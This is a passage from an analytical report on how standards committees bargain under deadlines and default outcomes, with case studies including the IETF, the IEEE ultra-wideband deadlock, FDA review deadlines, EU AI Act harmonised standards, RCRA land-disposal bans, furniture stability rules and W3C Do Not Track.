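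The disagreement comes from what each model holds fixed. Farrell and Simcoe's tie-breaker helps to choose between proposals whose quality is hidden. In Bonatti and Rantakari's model, members can see the quality of a finished design, but it is difficult to get them to develop a reasonable one. A committee could easily have both problems. The literature on arbitration covers the larger subject of how members bargain when they expect a higher authority to decide.

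### The evidence from internet standards

In the simplest model, higher stakes mean longer delays. Simcoe tested this prediction on the IETF in a 2010 paper (final version 2012). The data cover 3,521 working-group drafts, 2,601 of which were revised at least once.

Simcoe measured commercial conflict as the share of e-mail domains on a group's mailing list that belonged to companies, using the year before each draft was submitted. He calls this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. He compared standards with the IETF's unendorsed documents, which firms have little reason to fight over. If commercial participation slows standards more than it slows these documents, the difference is a plausible measure of the delay caused by fighting over the outcome.

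The main estimate is the 7.8 days given earlier, but the figure varies with the method.

| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point |
|---|---|
| All published documents | 7.8 |
| Standards matched with similar unendorsed documents | 6.8 |
| Documents from the same working group | 5.4 |
| Correcting for which documents become standards | 12.3 |
| Standards only, with no comparison documents | 4.2 |

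The 30-point rise in commercial participation during the 1990s adds roughly eight months to a typical standard if each point adds 7.8 days, and a little over five months if each point adds 5.4 days. The effect was largest for the protocols closest to users' applications, where firms were developing new products and had more to lose from the wrong standard.

But conflict explains only part of the slowdown. With each later year of submission, standards took 49 days longer on average and unendorsed documents took 31 days longer. Documents with no official endorsement to fight over therefore slowed by well over half as much as standards did.

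The inference has other weak points. Simcoe could tell only at a late stage whether a draft was meant to be a standard, and IETF participants told him that contested standards sometimes ended up as unendorsed documents. He therefore counted words such as "must" and "shall" in the first version as a sign that the authors intended a standard. This produced the 12.3-day estimate, though with much less precision. The main comparison also leaves out the drafts that were never published or were still unresolved, about 40 percent of the total. Company participation is an indirect measure of conflict, and a second measure, based on patents held by the authors' organisations, had only a small and statistically insignificant effect in the main comparison.

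Taken at face value, the results link higher stakes to longer delays in IETF groups, but they do not show that the groups were in a war of attrition. Higher stakes also lead to longer delays in Simcoe's own model, where members can make concessions instead of only waiting.

### A group that chose to disband

The clearest deadlock on record may be over ultra-wideband, a radio technology for very fast short-range connections. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) set up a task group, 802.15.3a, to write a standard for speeds of up to 480 megabits per second. eWeek dates the project's authorisation to January 2003, while Fierce Network's *UWB standard group to disband* says the group was formed in 2002.

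The many proposals soon narrowed to two designs. The WiMedia Alliance, led by Intel and several other firms, backed multiband OFDM, while Freescale Semiconductor and its allies in the UWB Forum backed direct-sequence ultra-wideband. A proposal needed 75 percent of the vote, so slightly more than a quarter of the voters could block either one. According to RCR Wireless News' *Plans for UWB standard end in acrimony* (2006), the group consistently failed to reach that threshold.

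Mannion (2006), in *Ultrawideband task group agrees to disagree*, reported on 18 January 2006 that the group had voted that week to disband. Microwave Journal's *UWB standardization collapses* gives 19 January as the official end and puts the vote at 94.7 percent in favour, a supermajority the members had not reached for any proposed standard.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Bob Heile, the task group's chairman according to minutes published by IEEE (2005), described the process as in "total deadlock". In his e-mail *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR*, Heile (2006) wrote that one camp would have accepted a joint proposal, while the other refused and had enough votes to block progress. He did not say which camp was which. Microwave Journal blamed both camps and said they had turned down a third company's solution that would have supported both designs.

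The simple model explains the long wait but not the ending. In that model, one side eventually concedes because each would rather accept the other's standard than have none. Here each camp could take its own design to market, and a firm that expects to do better that way than under its rival's standard has no reason to concede, however long the talks last. The WiMedia camp was already courting another standards body, the European Computer Manufacturers Association, in August 2005. Farrell and Simcoe cite the group as an example of how parallel development can deepen vested interests, since each faction was backed by its own consortium.

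Strong commercial rivalry does not always lead to this outcome. Network Computing's *UWB Derails But Wi-Fi Stays On Track* (2006) reports that, at the same IEEE meeting, the groups working on 802.11n, a faster version of Wi-Fi, agreed unanimously on a compromise draft. An Intel-led consortium had annoyed other members by holding that draft back for two months, but they at least had a compromise to wait for.

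## What deadlines do to negotiations

A deadline gives a war of attrition a fixed end, which changes both whether and when members concede.

A hard deadline is a date after which agreement is impossible or the default outcome applies, while a soft deadline is one that someone can move. How firmly a soft deadline binds depends on who can move it. Members who set their own date can postpone it whenever they all prefer to keep talking. A date set by an outsider is harder to move, but the outsider may not want to live with the consequences of enforcing it. Dates written into law fall between hard and soft, because the legislature can change them, but only by passing another law.

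### Why agreements come late

People who negotiate against a deadline often settle just before it. Williams (1983) found that in one sample of court cases, 70 percent settled in the 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day of the trial. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) saw the same pattern in experiments where pairs bargained anonymously by computer, within a time limit, over how to divide lottery tickets. When the terms of the bargaining changed, the concentration of agreements near the deadline changed much less than other features of the outcome.

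When delay does little harm, a party gains little by conceding early, since the other side may concede first. Holding out also signals that the party can wait, while an early concession may invite further demands.

Making the last proposal is also an advantage. In the running example, A and C each lose 25 points if there is no standard. If A proposes 26 with no time left for a counterproposal, C can accept and lose 24 points or refuse and lose 25. If C had the last proposal, it would do the same to A by proposing 44. Both therefore want to propose last, and if they both wait too long, they end up without a standard.

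*Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* reports an experiment in which pairs under more time pressure failed to agree more often and were less likely to settle on an equal split, although first proposals, concessions and settlements were very similar whatever the time pressure. Failures increased more among pairs whose first proposals conflicted more sharply. So a tighter deadline gave these bargainers less time to close the gap between them without making them more generous.

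A standards committee has to circulate its text, collect comments and hold a ballot before its official deadline, so its members need to agree months earlier. Members who wait until the official date to concede will miss it even if they all want a deal.

### How long a deadline should be

In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a coin toss at the right moment improved the outcome, and expecting it did not lead anyone to hold out. In the model in Damiano, Li and Suen's *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (2012), however, a deadline can cause stalling, where the parties stop conceding for a time and start again at the end, or deadlock, where they stop conceding for good. Extending the deadline hurts the parties when they are stalling and helps them when they are deadlocked.

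In Damiano and colleagues' model, two parties choose between two alternatives. A party may know that its own favourite is best for both. Otherwise, it is unsure whether its opponent's favourite is best for both or their interests conflict. Negotiating is itself a loss to the parties, but it can reveal what each one knows.

In a simplified version, developers A and C must choose between thresholds of 30 and 40. There is a 32 percent chance that 30 is better for both and a 32 percent chance that 40 is. In the remaining 36 percent of cases, A does better with 30 and C with 40. A can tell when 30 is better for both, and C can tell when 40 is. Each developer gets 10 more points from the threshold that is better for it than from the other, and loses one point for each month of talks. At the deadline, they vote simultaneously on whether to concede. If both concede or both hold out, a coin toss decides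 the threshold.

An unsure developer puts the chance of a real conflict of interest with its rival at 53 percent (36 out of 68). Conceding in the final vote gains it 5 points on average if its rival is right and loses it 5 if their interests conflict, so it concedes only if it thinks the chance of conflict is 50 percent or less. If they vote on the first day, both therefore hold out, and the coin toss picks the wrong threshold half the time, even when one of them knows which is right.

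Talking first can solve this. An unsure developer sometimes gives way during the talks, while one that knows it is right never does, so the longer C holds out, the more A suspects that C knows it is right. After about 18 days, A's estimate of the chance of conflict has fallen to 50 percent.

If the deadline is half a month away, the developers stop conceding after about 12 days and remain deadlocked until the coin toss. If the deadline is a little over three months away, they concede gradually for the first 18 days and then stall for two and a half months, because an unsure developer would rather wait for the final vote, where its rival may concede too. At the vote, every unsure developer gives way.

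| Procedure | Average gain per developer, in points |
|---|---|
| Vote on the first day | 5.0 |
| Deadline after half a month | 4.8 |
| Deadline after about three months | 5.5 |
| No deadline | 5.3 |
| Honest sharing of information on the first day | 8.2 |

Gains are measured relative to always getting the worse threshold, minus the loss from delay. The best deadline is the shortest one that still lets the developers use what they know. A longer deadline only adds delay, and a very short one is worse than no talks because the developers lose from the wait and still leave most of the decision to chance.

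A positive, finite deadline is best only when the initial conflict is moderate. If the chance of conflicting interests were 20 percent, unsure developers would concede in a vote on the first day without needing to talk. If it were 60 percent, they would need more than nine months to become willing to concede, and an immediate coin toss would leave them better off.

Setting a deadline this precisely would be hard for a real committee, since nobody knows the probabilities. The model also ends in a coin toss, whereas many committees that miss a deadline end up with no standard. Its most practical lesson is that whoever controls the deadline has to decide whether to extend it without knowing whether a committee that has not moved for two months is stalling or deadlocked. The two look the same from outside until the deadline arrives.

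### Whether decisions made near a deadline are worse

The best-known evidence on how deadlines affect negotiations comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the agency aimed to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months of application, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law required the agency to meet these deadlines, but they came with fees from drug companies, which critics had warned would make the agency too dependent on the industry.

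In 2008 the Harvard researchers Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied how the deadlines affected drug safety. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that they used approval times for all new types of drug molecule that the agency reviewed between 1950 and 2004. According to Relias Media's *News Briefs*, they originally found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were four to five times as likely to be withdrawn later or to need serious safety warnings as drugs approved earlier or after the deadline.

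The FDA then found mistakes in the data. Carpenter acknowledged them in a published letter but said the agency's records also contained errors and that the conclusion still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports a corrected 15 percent chance of severe safety problems for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying one would change the rate by more than a percentage point. The size of the effect is therefore much less certain than the original headline suggested.

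In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three co-authors again found that drug approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved just before deadlines had more safety problems afterwards. Data from the agency's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may have cut short discussion late in a review.

Haste is a plausible explanation for the problems among drugs approved near a deadline. Difficult applications probably take longer to review, which could by itself explain some of these problems, but drugs approved after the deadline took longer still and, in the original analysis, did not have the same high rate of problems. However, the agency may also have let its most worrying cases run late. Psychiatric Times quotes the researchers as saying that relying more on staffing and less on deadlines would be just as efficient without the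 added safety risk.

The FDA evidence applies only indirectly to committees, because the FDA is a single agency making a yes-or-no decision, while a committee needs its members to agree on a text. A committee short of time can narrow the text, leave out a disputed clause or put off objections until the next edition. Any of these could lower the standard's quality, but the damage is harder to count than drug withdrawals. The FDA findings suggest that a committee's record of meeting its deadlines is, by itself, weak evidence of whether they are working.

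### The European standards for AI

The European Union's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one written at the European Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Companies can comply without such a standard, but they must then show in some other way that they meet the law.

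In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the first deadline as April 2025, which the committee missed. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and set a new deadline of August, which the committee also missed.

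The reasons given for the delay are mostly practical. The European Commission's later request notes that the 2023 request covered a proposed law, and the final Act appeared only in July 2024. Slides published by the Council of the European Union say that the standards are highly complex and the first of their kind, that consensus takes time, and that many of the experts who joined were new to drafting standards. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. These explanations are compatible, because a committee can have many participants and still lack people who know how to write a standard. They could account for the delay without any strategic stalling, although they do not rule it out.

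The next deadline was more serious. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the slides projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of that year. In autumn 2025, the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's work changed the procedure. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 30 September they stopped registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. In mid-October they adopted two further measures:

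- A small drafting group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts before passing them to the working groups for information and final comments.
- If national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual second ballot, the Formal Vote.

The aim was to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), if there is no Formal Vote, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

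MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that the leaders of several standards projects asked for the consensus process back after the boards handed the most delayed drafts to handpicked experts. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), an article by the law firm CMS, describes committee members' warnings of serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the working groups and national bodies would still see every draft. The committee's chair took the experts' concerns into account in a plan to implement the measures.

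National bodies can still block a draft by voting against it at the enquiry, but the measures gave the drafting group more power over what the others vote on. They also weakened the position of a member who broadly supports a draft but wants changes. Such a member could previously ask for changes before the second ballot, but now must either oppose the whole text or wait for the next edition.

Outside scrutiny has also grown. The EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in the summer of 2025 after a complainant had asked the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts in JTC 21, according to the European Ombudsman. In November 2026 she asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

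Instead of waiting, the Commission could adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", under Article 41 of the AI Act. It may do so if the standards bodies do not deliver in time and it expects no suitable standard within a reasonable period. Companies that follow these rules also get the presumption of compliance. But writing them requires expertise, and the Commission had just blamed the delays on a shortage of expertise.

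The EU postponed the duties instead. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and its Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that standards and guidance should be ready before the rules applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The Parliament and the member states' governments had largely agreed on the new dates by March 2026, but they failed to reach a deal on 28 April because they disagreed about AI in products that other safety laws already cover. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Update* noted that the August date still applied to companies. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after a nine-hour session, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun.

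| What was due | Original date | Revised date |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | August 2025, then a target of late 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

By October 2026 one of the requested standards had reached the Official Journal: EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems of high-risk AI providers. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that it was the first. The working group had agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the technical boards began the meeting at which they shortened the procedure. A public enquiry on the draft then ran until 22 January 2026, and the Commission announced the listing on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).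 The text therefore took a year to gain legal effect, even though nobody in the working group opposed it.

The other standards were still in development that October. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, lists drafts on subjects including risk management, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and human oversight. Between November 2025 and July, the committee also split a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight into three.

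### Whether a movable date still matters

JTC 21 missed both of the Commission's dates, but the dates still changed how it worked. As the August 2026 date approached, pressure to deliver led the technical boards to put new projects on hold and change how the committee drafted and voted, well before it had produced most of the standards. The FDA's deadlines were not legally binding either, and approvals still clustered before them.

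The running example suggests why a movable date can work. Suppose A and C each expect to lose 12 points if the talks are extended, 2 from delay and 10 from the threshold they hope to win. They can't both be right, because their combined loss from any threshold is at least 30 points. If they are certain of an extension, A will accept nothing above 32 and C nothing below 38, so they cannot agree. If they think there is an even chance that the date will hold and leave them with no standard, each expects to lose 18.5 points by refusing a deal. Both would then accept anything from 31.5 to 38.5. The bargaining zone disappears only when they put the chance of an extension above about 77 percent.

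A deadline can put pressure on members even if they aren't certain it is fixed, but they do have to doubt that it will move. Each extension makes that doubt harder to sustain. Moving the date also affects members differently. If duties begin only when the standards are ready, a company that dislikes the duties gains from slow drafting. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, but the final law uses fixed dates. This weakens the incentive to delay but doesn't remove it, because the EU has already postponed the duties once on the grounds that standards were late.

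In October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules for European standard-setting. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the rules would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission can use common specifications. The proposal aims to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, and the Parliament and the governments still have to approve it. If the Commission became more willing to write these specifications itself, members who missed a deadline would risk losing control of the text as well as time.

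## What happens if the committee fails to agree

A deadline puts pressure on members only if something unwelcome follows it. What follows is the default outcome, which can take several forms:

- **No standard.** Each firm carries on as it likes.
- **The old standard.** While a committee revises a text, the existing edition stays in force.
- **Each party's own rule.** Firms publish separate policies or back rival specifications, as the two ultra-wideband camps did.
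- **A rule written by an authority.** The US Education Department can write its own text when its negotiators fail to agree, and the European Commission can adopt common specifications.
- **An automatic strict rule.** A legislature writes a ban or limit in advance, and it takes effect on a set date unless someone replaces it.

An authority that threatens to write a rule still has to write it, whereas an automatic rule takes effect unless someone stops it.

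### The reversion point

A default can change what parties agree to even if it never takes effect. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) shows this with a model of local referendums on public spending. An official who wants the largest possible budget makes one proposal, which voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level the law has already fixed, often called the reversion point.

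Suppose the median voter wants a budget of m, and all voters dislike overspending and underspending equally. If the reversion point s is below m, the official can win approval for a budget as high as 2m − s, which is as far above the median voter's ideal as s is below it. With m at $100 million:

| Budget if voters reject the proposal | Largest budget they will approve |
|---|---|
| $80 million | $120 million |
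| $40 million | $160 million |
| Zero | $200 million |

If the reversion point is already $100 million or more, no higher budget can pass. Voters who want moderate spending are therefore worst off when rejection would close the schools. "Zero-base budgeting" is a reform meant to restrain agencies by making them justify their whole budget afresh. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that, for programmes most people want to keep, a reversion point of zero could instead give an agency more power to demand money.

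A change in Oregon's school funding rules later provided a test. Until 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its levy often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" kept the fallback at or above the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The effect should be weaker in a standards committee, because its members can usually make counterproposals, while school voters face a single proposer.

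### Four developers with a costlier failure

In the running example, A, B, C and D want the threshold t at 20, 30, 50 and 80. If each would rather let the committee fail than accept a threshold more than 25 points from their own, no threshold can win unanimous support. If failure is worse for them, and each would accept a threshold up to 40 points away to avoid it, A accepts anything up to 60 and D anything from 40. B and C accept that range too, so the bargaining zone is 40 to 60.

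A's and D's preferences are 60 points apart, so a zone of agreement appears once the penalty for failure reaches 30 points each, and it widens by two points for each further point of penalty. With a 40-point penalty, the four developers lose 80 points in total if they agree on t = 50, compared with 160 if they fail. No developer has changed its mind about the right threshold, and none incurs the penalty if they reach a deal.

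Being the proposer is also more valuable when failure to agree would be worse for the developers. The table lists each developer's best proposal if it can make only one.

| Proposer | Three votes needed, failure costs 25 | Three votes needed, failure costs 40 | Unanimity, failure costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 45 or 55 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 55 | 70 | 60 |

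With three votes needed, the possible results range from 25 to 55 under the milder default and from 20 to 70 under the harsher one. This is Romer and Rosenthal's result applied to a committee, where a proposer can ask more of the other members when they fear failure more. A body that makes failure painful therefore has more reason to care who drafts the text. Unanimity keeps the results closer together because A and D can each still refuse a proposal that would give them a loss of more than 40.

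The default can also be a value of t that a regulator would impose. If that value is 10, the losses from failure are 10 for A, 20 for B, 40 for C and 70 for D. All four would then prefer any value between 10 and 30 to the default, far below the 80 that D wants. A loses least from failure, so it is in the strongest position to hold out for 20.

### When one member likes the default

Now suppose the regulator would impose a t of 50, exactly what C wants. C loses nothing if the talks fail, so it has no reason to accept any other number. It can block every alternative even if only three votes are needed, because A and B want a lower threshold and D wants a higher one, so those three can't agree on a change. The same would happen if 50 were the old standard and the committee were trying to revise it.

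A developer can also like the default because failure hurts it less than it hurts the others. If A, B and C would each lose 40 points from failure but D would lose only 10, D will accept nothing below 70 and A will accept nothing above 60. To get D to agree to 60, the others would have to offer it concessions worth at least 10 points. B and C would have room to offer them, but A would already be at its limit.

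D, a member that is content with the default while the talks continue, might still attend every meeting. If walking out would prompt a regulator to step in, D does best by staying, raising objections and letting the talks run on. Such a member can wait indefinitely, unlike the firms in a war of attrition, and a longer deadline only gives it more time.

### Regulation as a threat

Governments often threaten to legislate so that firms have more to lose if they fail to agree. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf described this as bargaining in the "shadow of hierarchy", where firms negotiate among themselves or with officials, knowing that the state could decide for them.

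*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) presents an economic model of bargaining between a regulator and a polluter under a threat of this kind. In a simplified version, a law would force an industry to cut pollution by 100 tonnes at a cost of $100 million. The industry could make the same cut for $80 million if it chose its own methods. Both sides think the law has an even chance of passing.

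Without an agreement, the industry expects to pay $50 million on average, so it will accept any voluntary cut up to 62.5 tonnes. The regulator expects an average cut of 50 tonnes from pursuing the law. If it cares only about that average, it will accept any voluntary cut of at least 50 tonnes. The bargaining zone runs from 50 to 62.5 tonnes, and bargaining power determines where in that range the two sides settle.

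If the chance of a law rises to 90 percent, the zone runs from 90 to 112.5 tonnes, so a regulator in a strong position could get more than the law would have required. If the chance falls to 20 percent, the zone runs from 20 to 25 tonnes. Agreement is possible in all three cases, so readers can infer little about how demanding a voluntary standard is from the fact that it exists. If industry offers just enough to make the threat go away, as critics commonly complain, the standard falls at the bottom of the range.

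The chance of a law also depends on what the industry does. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) treats both the threat and its probability as results of a political contest in which interest groups spend resources to influence the outcome. An industry can therefore lobby to weaken the threat before it bargains. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argues that some government-sponsored voluntary programmes may be weak tools that officials use when political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible, in which case the programme would show that the threat had failed.

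Members must also believe in the same threat. Suppose failure costs the developers 40 points if a regulator steps in and 25 if it does not. Under unanimity, a zone of agreement opens only if they put the chance of intervention at one in three or higher. If A thinks the chance is 50 percent but D thinks it is 10 percent, A will accept at most 52.5 and D will accept no less than 53.5, so the talks fail.

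A threat against a whole industry also creates a free-rider problem, because a firm can leave the work of avoiding it to others. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that must meet a joint emissions target or face a tax, and finds that a sub-group of firms would still have reason to take part despite the free-riding. This is encouraging for an emissions total, where one firm's extra effort can make up for another's inaction, but less so for a safety threshold, because one firm's caution does not make another's models safer.

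The empirical work supports the first step of the theory better than the rest. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary environmental agreements by European industries and found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves. The portable generator standards fit the same pattern, but the low compliance with them suggests that firms willing to make an agreement may not make a strict one or keep it.

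### Automatic bans on hazardous waste

In 1984 the US Congress wrote the consequence of missed deadlines into law rather than relying on a threat. It amended the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste, to ban the disposal of such waste on land by fixed dates. Companies could continue to bury waste that met treatment standards, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could set for each type. If the EPA failed to act in time, the ban would in most cases take effect under these provisions, which people called "hammers".

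Congress had little faith in the agency under President Reagan. *Congress in 1984* (Conner, 1984) links the hammer to a "profound distrust" of his environmental administration. A slow agency would normally have suited companies that wanted to keep using cheap landfills. Under the hammer, however, they could lose the right to use landfills if the agency set no treatment standard, so they needed it to finish. Environmental groups and firms that sold waste treatment had less to fear from the default.

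The dates in EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for First Third Scheduled Wastes* (1988) show how closely the agency worked to them.

| Wastes | Date in the law | EPA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Issued 7 November 1986 |
| "California list" of liquid and other wastes | 8 July 1987 | Issued 8 July 1987 |
| First third of the remaining wastes | 8 August 1988 | In effect 8 August 1988 |

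In 1987, the agency set no treatment standard for California-list wastes containing free cyanides or certain metals, and the ban written by Congress applied. The 1988 rule also left some wastes without treatment standards. Under the law's "soft hammer" provision, companies could still send those wastes to landfills that met minimum technical requirements if they certified that they had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative. The full ban would follow in May 1990 if the agency had still not set standards.

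The same programme offers a rough comparison. For wastes that the agency identified as hazardous after 1984, Congress required treatment standards within six months but attached no automatic ban. EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* acknowledges that the agency missed those deadlines. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued, and the agency agreed to a new schedule in a court settlement. The agency did meet the deadlines backed by an automatic ban, but the threat of a ban may not explain the whole difference. Six months is much less than the two years or more that the agency had for the original wastes, and staff working to meet the deadlines for those wastes may have neglected the newer ones.

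An automatic default has to be tolerable enough that the affected parties don't get it repealed. Congress allowed the agency to postpone a ban nationally by up to two years if there was too little treatment capacity, and to give individual companies up to two one-year extensions. These exceptions weakened the penalty but also gave companies less reason to ask Congress to repeal it. The method is also hard for the legislature, which has to write a workable rule before the experts have finished. According to *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, a law journal article, many of the provisions read more like an agency's regulations than like legislation.

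### Furniture that tips over

The STURDY Act, which became law on 29 December 2022, made a rule from an authority the default. Chests of drawers can fall on small children who climb them, and a voluntary standard from ASTM International, a private standards body, had long covered this danger. Its test used a 50-pound weight on one open drawer, with the others empty. Critics considered this unrealistic because children open several full drawers at once and furniture often stands on carpet.

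The Act required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to make a stability standard mandatory within a year. The tests had to reflect children weighing up to 60 pounds, loaded drawers and carpeted floors. But if ASTM or a similar body published a standard that met these conditions within 60 days, the Commission had to adopt that text instead of writing its own.

The default was credible because the Commission had issued its own rule the month before. The main furniture trade association opposed that rule and preferred the ASTM route. Parents who had lost children to falling furniture also campaigned for the Act. ASTM published its revised standard in February 2023, within the 60 days. The Commission adopted it in April, and it became mandatory for furniture made after 1 September.

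Sixty days is far too short to write a standard from nothing, and the ASTM committee had been working on the revision for years. The Act is therefore better evidence that a default can make a committee finish a nearly complete text than that it can resolve a deep disagreement. Congress also fixed the minimum content in advance, so the committee could not offer just enough to avoid the default, and its members could keep control of the wording only by meeting Congress's conditions.

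### The Do Not Track group

In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, formed a group to standardise Do Not Track, a browser setting that sends websites a signal asking them not to track the user. Sending the signal was technically simple, but the group had to decide what a website must do when it received one. The group's members included browser makers, advertising companies and privacy advocates.

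Advertisers wanted to keep collecting data for several purposes even when a user objected, while privacy advocates wanted most of the collection to stop. The two sides also disagreed about whether a browser could switch the setting on by default, as Microsoft announced it would in 2012. The group was supposed to finish that year, but the W3C extended its charter.

Several members had an acceptable alternative to agreement. Advertisers already ran their own opt-out programme and could keep tracking anyone who had not opted out. Browser makers could block tracking cookies without anyone's consent. Some privacy advocates thought a weak standard would be worse than none, because it would give users false assurance. If each side preferred its own alternative to anything the other would accept, the chairs could not have brokered a deal.

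The Federal Trade Commission and the White House had encouraged the W3C's Do Not Track project, and members of Congress had introduced bills to require something similar, though none passed. In July 2013 the working group's chairs rejected the advertisers' main proposal, and the Digital Advertising Alliance, their trade body, left in September. The remaining members continued for several years, but few websites honoured the signal. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 without an official standard. California later required many businesses to honour a similar browser signal, the Global Privacy Control, so the technology was not what prevented Do Not Track from succeeding.

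| Case | Deadline | Default | Who could live with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste | Fixed dates from 1986 to 1990 | Automatic ban, with some exceptions | Environmental groups and treatment firms | Rules on or just before the first three dates |
| Furniture stability | 60 days | A rule written by the Commission | The Commission, which had one ready | Standard published in time and made mandatory |
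| Do Not Track | 2012, then extended | No standard, and each party's own measures | Advertisers, browser makers and some privacy advocates | No official standard |

The cases differ in more than their defaults. EPA could issue a rule over the objections of waste producers, while the W3C group needed broad agreement and then voluntary adoption. The furniture committee had a narrower technical problem and a shared aim, whereas the Do Not Track members disagreed about whether most tracking should happen at all. Even so, the companies with most to lose from a rule faced very different consequences if the work stopped. Waste producers and furniture makers would face a rule they disliked. Advertisers would face one only if Congress passed a law, and they could reasonably bet that it would not.

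## Negotiated rulemaking and its record

In negotiated rulemaking, a US agency and the interests that a regulation will affect try to agree on its text before the agency proposes it. Agencies write most rules without such talks, so researchers can compare the two methods, but they have long disagreed about the results.

Ordinarily an agency drafts a rule, publishes it for comment, and issues a final version with its reasons. Anyone the rule harms can then ask a court to review it. By the late 1970s, critics thought this encouraged companies and campaigners to save their best arguments for litigation. The lawyer Peter Schuck suggested in 1979 that agencies preside over "structured bargaining" between the affected groups. Harter (1982) turned the idea into a working procedure in a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies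 work. Harter attributed the "malaise" of rulemaking to a lack of agreement about both its procedures and the nature of regulation.

*Reg Neg Redux* (Schuck and Kochevar, 2014) recounts how the procedure developed. The Administrative Conference of the United States recommended it in 1982 as an experiment, and the Federal Aviation Administration tried it first, on flight and duty hours for aircrew. But agencies were unsure of their legal authority, and only five had issued negotiated rules by 1990. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 confirmed that authority, and Congress made the Act permanent in 1996.

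### From convening to public comment

The Act lets an agency choose whether to negotiate a rule, though other laws require negotiation on certain subjects. Before choosing negotiation, the agency head must decide that it is in the public interest. The agency head considers, among other things, whether the rule affects a limited number of identifiable interests, whether a balanced committee could represent them in good faith, and whether the committee is likely to agree within a fixed time. An outside convener can help identify the parties.

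The agency then publishes a notice that lists the affected interests, the people it proposes to represent them, and a target date for the proposed rule. Anyone who feels unrepresented has 30 days to apply for a seat. The committee should have no more than 25 members unless the agency decides it needs more, and at least one member must come from the agency. An excluded group cannot challenge the choice of members in court.

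The committee meets in public and can set its own ground rules. The agency may appoint a neutral facilitator to chair the meetings if the committee approves. The committee can replace unanimity with a weaker definition of consensus only if every member agrees, so each member starts with a veto that the others cannot take away.

If the committee reaches consensus, it sends the agency a proposed rule and a report. The agency is expected to use that text as its own proposal, as far as the law allows. It then takes public comments as usual and can still change the rule. Courts give a negotiated rule no extra deference.

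If the talks fail, the agency can write its own proposal or drop the subject, so it negotiates as one member among many but also controls the default outcome. Harter wanted the agency's representative to have full power to negotiate but not to command. According to *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2024), a tribute in a law journal, the representative could also tell the others what the agency would probably do without a deal, so that they knew their "default option".

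### Four developers and a regulator's draft

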